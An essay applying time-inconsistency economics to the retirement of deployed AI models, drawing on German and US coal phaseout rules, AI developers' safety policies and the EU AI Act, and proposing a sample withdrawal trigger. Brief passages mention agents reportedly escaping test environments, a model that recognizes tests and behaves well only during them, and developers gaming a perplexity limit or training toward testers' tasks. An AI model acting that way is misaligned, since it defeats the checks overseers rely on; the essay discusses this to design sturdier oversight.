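*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain. If it announced that it would never build levees there, and people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build there anyway and the government then builds the levees.

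Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when someone makes it can stop being best later, even if nobody's goals have changed. The government in the example makes the best choice for the future at every point, so the problem isn't shortsightedness. It arises because people act on what they expect the government to do, and by the time the government decides, it can no longer influence those actions.

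Kydland and Prescott showed this with two periods. Call people's decisions x₁ and x₂, the government's policies π₁ and π₂, and the result for society S. X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions respond to policy. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ adjusts it until

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0,

meaning that no further small change would help. A government that could bind itself beforehand would add another term to the left side:

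(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ measures how much people's early decisions respond to the later policy they expect. The government that waits ignores this factor, because people have already made those decisions.

The same thing can happen with AI. In the earlier example of growing dependence, the expected harm from a model in year 3 was 15 and the loss from withdrawing it was 20, so an honest regulator kept it running. Suppose customers could have cut that loss to 4 by spending 1 on fallbacks. If they had, the regulator would have withdrawn the model, because the expected harm would have exceeded the loss. Customers prepare if they expect the regulator to be firm and save their money if they expect it to give in, and either choice gives the regulator a reason to do what they expected.

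Society usually does better with the firm regulator. If q is the chance that evidence of danger appears, the average loss is 1 + 4q with preparation and 15q without it, so preparing reduces the loss whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Customers may still prefer to stay unprepared, because that keeps the model running and much of the harm may fall on other people.

Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change, for example by having Congress pass rules that take effect only after two years. Lawmakers then can't change a rule to escape an immediate problem. The drawback is that replacing a bad rule also takes two years. They would have allowed faster changes in emergencies, but the renewed orders for the J.H. Campbell coal plant show how broadly an official can define an emergency.

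### The parts of a trigger

Anyone who writes a retirement trigger has to settle six things.

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "When the system is no longer safe" | A number or event that outsiders can check |
| Judge | The system's owner | Someone who gains nothing from continued use |
| If nobody acts | The system keeps running | The withdrawal starts |
| Exceptions | Any unforeseen circumstance, renewable | Named uses, with a final end date |
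| Payment | Negotiated once the trigger is met | Agreed beforehand, and lower for owners who wait |
| Repeal | Takes effect at once | Takes effect after a delay, and never for a trigger already met |

What happens if nobody acts matters because people who want to keep a system often need only a delay. They can ask for another study if the withdrawal requires a new decision, but if it will happen by default, they have to persuade an official to take responsibility for stopping it.

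### Germany kept its closing dates and missed its reviews

Germany's 2020 coal law set 2038 as the end date for coal power, with interim limits on capacity. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2020), the limits were about 15 GW each of hard coal and lignite by 2022, then 8 GW of hard coal and 9 GW of lignite by 2030. The auctions that compensated owners for closing their plants ended in 2023. Since then, the grid regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has been able to ban plants from burning coal without paying their owners, starting with the oldest plants. It must give 30 months' notice, so a ban issued in September 2026 would take effect in March 2029.

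In September 2026 Germany's regulator announced that enough coal plants had already left the market to meet the 2029 limit, so for the third time it did not need to issue a new ban (Bundesnetzagentur's *Coal phaseout* (2026)). It had earlier accepted bids from 41 plants with about 10.7 GW of capacity and banned three others with 1.4 GW.

Costs, as well as the law, are driving Germany's coal exit. Clean Energy Wire's *Driven by markets, Germany's coal exit remains on track amid energy crisis* quotes the power company EnBW's estimate that hard coal costs 17.3 to 29.3 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, against 4.3 to 9.2 cents for new onshore wind. Carbon pricing adds about 7 cents to the cost of coal. Hauke Hermann, a researcher who took part in the talks that led to the law, thinks coal could be gone by about 2031. Germany's exit therefore doesn't show whether the government would enforce a ban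 on many profitable plants.

Two of the scheduled reviews were not delivered on time. The law requires the government to report in 2026, 2029 and 2032 on whether it can bring the closures planned for after 2030 forward by up to three years, which would end coal power as early as 2035. The 2026 report was due on August 15, but the economy ministry postponed it to late spring or early summer 2027 to include the results of auctions for new gas plants (Clean Energy Wire's *Government pushes German coal exit stocktake to 2027*). The previous government never delivered the first major evaluation, due in 2022.

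The ministry's reason is fair, since the gas plants will affect how much power Germany has after 2031. The missed reviews did limited damage because they could only have brought closures forward, and the existing dates stayed in force. If every closure had needed a favorable review, the same two delays could have kept plants open without anyone deciding that they should stay.

#### An exception with an outside check

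Germany also has a narrow exception. When an owner wants to close a plant, the companies that run the high-voltage lines check whether the grid needs it. If so, the plant leaves the market and goes into a reserve, where it runs only to keep the grid stable. By the end of 2025 the reserve held about 6.7 GW of hard coal capacity.

After the war with Iran drove up gas prices in 2026, some politicians and companies wanted to use reserve plants to make electricity cheaper. One consultancy estimated that this could cut wholesale prices for 2027 by up to 5 percent and raise the power sector's emissions by up to 10 percent. Clean Energy Wire's *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed* (2026) cites a report that the economy ministry thought European Union approval "highly doubtful to impossible," because Germany wasn't short of power. The ministry is still looking for a legal way to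 use the plants for this purpose, but the limit on their use is still in place, partly because the German government can't change it alone.

### The promise to stop burning coal by 2028

American coal plants use water to clean their smoke and carry away ash, and the water picks up arsenic, mercury and other pollutants. In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told most plants to install better treatment by the end of 2025, but units whose owners promised to stop burning coal permanently by the end of 2028 could keep using settling ponds, which are much cheaper. This was a reasonable bargain, because a treatment system that runs for three years is mostly a waste of money.

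In 2024 the EPA went further and required plants to stop discharging several kinds of wastewater by the end of 2029. It kept the 2028 bargain and offered a similar one to units that would stop burning coal by the end of 2034. Owners of the units in this second group had to give notice by December 31, 2025.

That same day, the EPA published a rule that loosened both bargains. It moved the notice date to the end of 2031 (EPA (2025)) and the latest date for ending the discharges from 2029 to 2034. Owners can now switch in and out of the 2034 group until the end of 2034. Permit officials can also give more time to a plant that "backs out of a commitment" to stop burning coal, as the public power association APPA puts it, because of unexpected changes in local demand or the regional capacity market. The EPA also said that for a year it wouldn't penalize certain violations by plants that qualified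 for extra time and were waiting for new permits.

These changes removed most of the 2034 promise's value to owners. Owners used to gain five years by promising to stop burning coal. Now an owner who promises nothing may also have until the end of 2034, although a permit can set an earlier date.

#### Why the EPA let plants out

The EPA's explanation in the Federal Register (2025) relies mainly on rising demand for power, especially from data centers. Georgia Power's list of large projects seeking electricity more than doubled in 2025, from 22.8 GW to 51.1 GW. PJM's capacity auction for 2026–27 exceeded its requirement by only 139 MW, less than many single coal units produce. The agency also cited long waits for treatment equipment. One South Carolina utility submitted a schedule showing it couldn't finish its system before December 2031.

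Some of these pressures were real, and a plant that a city needs shouldn't have to close because of a form its owner filed in 2021. But the EPA declined to list the conditions a plant must meet to get more time, and left the decision to permit officials. It called extensions a last resort and requires detailed schedules and public progress reports, which make an extension harder to get but don't set a final date for it.

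Southern Company had promised to stop burning coal in 12 units by 2028. Two closed, and state regulators refused to let two others close. Some have switched or plan to switch to another fuel, which also keeps the promise, and the rest moved to other rules so that they could continue burning coal. In April 2025 a coal industry group counted 29 units across the country that had committed to retire by 2028, and it asked the EPA to release them from that commitment as quickly as possible.

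The bargain had a flaw from the start, because owners got their reward first and had to close their plants last. Suppose a treatment system costs $100 million and money is worth 7 percent a year. Putting off the purchase for five years saves

$100 million − ($100 million ÷ 1.07⁵) ≈ $29 million.

An owner who was fairly sure of keeping a plant open would gain by promising to close it and reversing the decision later. A $30 million deposit, returned when the plant stopped burning coal, would have removed that gain. The owner could still have kept a plant that turned out to be valuable, but would have lost the deposit.

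A deposit wouldn't have stopped the EPA from changing the rule and refunding the money. The agency pointed out that courts let it revise earlier decisions if it explains itself, and that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for doing so. One commenter objected that states, tribes and local communities had planned permits and health protections around the original schedule, but the EPA dismissed this as too speculative. These groups had acted on the government's promise, as Kydland and Prescott would have wanted, and the change left them worse off than if they hadn't.

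### Which designs held

Germany's final closure date and its bans without compensation have lasted through two elections and an energy crisis. Parliament wrote them into law and owners have already accepted billions of euros in return, so reopening the deal would probably involve the European Union's competition authorities. The American promises rested on rules that one agency could rewrite within a year. The economics also differed, since German coal was losing money while American utilities expected demand to rise sharply. With the same prices, Germany might have weakened its law too.

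In both countries, the first dates to slip were those that depended on someone finishing a report or filing a notice. The trigger for withdrawing an AI system should therefore depend on as few such steps as possible, and a missed step should make the withdrawal happen sooner.

### What AI developers have promised

Most safety frameworks that AI companies publish deal with training or releasing a new model. They have much less on withdrawing a model that customers already use.

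Anthropic has gone further than most AI companies in committing in advance to withdraw a model. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, explained what the company would do if a released model proved more capable than its tests had shown, but Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to remove one. Under the more definite October 2024 version, Anthropic would "de-deploy" a model in use if it needed stronger safeguards and temporary measures couldn't reduce the risk enough. It would offer a less capable model until the safeguards were ready. This gave the policy a retirement trigger and a fallback, but Anthropic itself decided whether the condition was met.

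Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, and in February 2026 it published a third version that dropped its unilateral promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. The company argued that pausing while less careful rivals continued could make the world less safe. That may be true, but rivals were also developing models in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down, although no binding rule required it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. But nobody outside the company could have counted on the delay, and neither measure is a rule for withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks already use.

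OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires managers to approve a safety argument before general release and to keep reviewing the safeguards afterward.

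The code of practice under the EU's AI Act covers models already in use. Its safety chapter, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, commits companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks are unacceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the European Commission can question them. By the time a company has to apply those criteria to a model in use, it may have millions of customers paying for that model.

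### What the European Commission can do

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test a general-purpose model independently of its provider, and Article 93 lets it ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the act, withdrawing a product means stopping its further supply. Recalling it means getting it back or disabling it for people who already have it, so taking an unsafe model away from a hospital that uses it would be a recall.

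Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses to comply. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue, so a company about to lose its main product might find paying the fine cheaper than complying, though defying the Commission would have other legal and commercial consequences.

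Article 93 gives a strong regulator, the Commission, the power to decide whether a model must be withdrawn. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can accept binding promises in place of a withdrawal, which gives a cooperative company time to repair a fault. But the default is weak for a retirement trigger, because the model stays on the market if the Commission does nothing, and the article sets no deadline for a decision.

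The Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 93 to take a model off the market. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over their agents' escapes from test environments. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers think the act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority.

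### Agreed limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far their models exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

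Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is

1 ÷ 0.5 = 2,

as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum figure.

The proposal is right to apply the limit before release, when a model has no customers and nobody would lose a tool they depend on. That largely avoids the flood-plain problem, although investors would still object. But the limit can't replace a retirement trigger, because a model below the limit may have a dangerous fault that people discover only after a year of use.

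Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the measure would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. That training can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting text.

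A developer could game the figure by mixing the model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a very large vocabulary. If the model had given the correct word a probability of 50 percent, the mixture would give it about 25 percent, and perplexity would rise from 2 to about 4. The words would stay in the same order of probability, so a model that always picks the most likely word would give the same answers. An auditor with full access would probably catch this, but could find it harder to show that a company had chosen its training methods to stay under a limit.

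Kaplan's objection is strong against using perplexity as the only measure. A set of tests on dangerous tasks, which outsiders choose and frequently change, would be harder to game and closer to what people fear. It would also cost more and cause more arguments about what counts as passing.

### A sample trigger

The following trigger is for a model that runs on its provider's servers and can act as an agent. The thresholds are illustrative.

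| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | In 1,000 new simulated tasks each month, the model takes a forbidden action, such as using a stolen password, in 5 or more. One confirmed serious case in real use also counts |
| Judge | A testing body that a regulator picks at random from an approved list, paid from a levy on all providers |
| If nobody acts | The provider restricts the model's riskiest powers at once. The testers run another 1,000 tasks within three days. If the model fails 5 or more again, or no result appears, the provider suspends it the next day |
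| Exceptions | Named critical uses whose fallback has failed, for 14 days, renewable once |
| Payment | The provider runs the fallback at cost and gets nothing for lost profits. If the alarm was false, the levy repays customers' proven costs |
| Repeal | Changes take effect after 12 months and don't apply to a suspension already under way |

The threshold has to balance false alarms against missed dangers. Suppose an acceptable model takes a forbidden action in about 2 of every 1,000 tasks, and a dangerous one does so in about 10. Chance will sometimes make either model look like the other. If the tasks are independent, the odds are as follows.

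| Suspend the model if it fails | Chance of suspending an acceptable model in a year | Chance of missing a dangerous model in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more tasks | 84% | 1% |
| 6 or more tasks | 18% | 7% |
| 8 or more tasks | 1% | 22% |
| 5 or more tasks, then 5 or more in a retest | 3% | 6% |

The retest does better on both counts than a single test with a threshold of 6. An acceptable model needs a retest only about every other year, and hospitals would tolerate a three-day restriction that often. A rule that shut down an acceptable model almost every year would soon lose its supporters, and the government would probably repeal it.

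The stricter rule with a threshold of 8 has fewer false alarms, but it is a poor bargain if the danger is large. Take the earlier invented case of a model with a 5 percent chance of a flaw that would cause $10 billion of expected damage every 90 days, or about $3.3 billion a month. Using the retest rule instead prevents expected damage of about

5% × (22% − 6%) × $3.3 billion ≈ $26 million a month.

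If a false 30-day suspension costs users $100 million, the extra false alarms cost less than $1 million a month.

These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in actual use. A dangerous model that can recognize a test and behave well during it may pass every month, so the trigger also counts real incidents, although someone has to detect them first. A provider could also train its model on tasks like the testers' until it passed, without making it any safer. Using new tasks each month and keeping the testers' methods secret would make this harder.

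### When the trigger is wrong

A fixed trigger will sometimes require a withdrawal that does more harm than good. It might be met during a flu epidemic, when hospitals have no spare staff, or during a cyberattack that banks are using the model to fight. The people who wrote the trigger can't have foreseen every such case. An official with discretion could compare the expected harm from keeping the model running (p × H) with the loss from withdrawing it that day (C), and choose the smaller.

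This objection is serious, but exceptions for particular uses answer much of it. In the earlier example, 8 of the provider's 40 units of work an hour were critical. If all 8 got an exception, the suspension would still stop 80 percent of the model's use. It could remove less than 80 percent of the danger, though, because a faulty check on drug doses may do more harm than thousands of faulty homework answers. The judge should therefore refuse an exception when the fault affects the critical use itself.

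Exceptions bring back the flood-plain problem, because a hospital that expects one has less reason to pay for a fallback. But refusing the exception would punish patients for the hospital managers' choices. It is better to grant it and penalize the hospital afterward, for example with a public report and a higher levy the next year. The provider also shouldn't earn more from an exception than it costs to run the model, because the profit would give the provider a reason to want its customers unprepared.

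A trigger can also be too strict to work. If it requires more than any government would do in a crisis, officials will ignore it the first time it is met, and customers will stop preparing for later withdrawals. A 30-day suspension with a tested fallback is easier to carry out than a permanent ban.

A legislature can override any of these commitments by passing a new law. When it does, it can copy the permission to keep running that Germany gave two lignite units in 2022, which named the plants and set an end date of March 31, 2024. The permission ended on that date because the government chose not to extend it.
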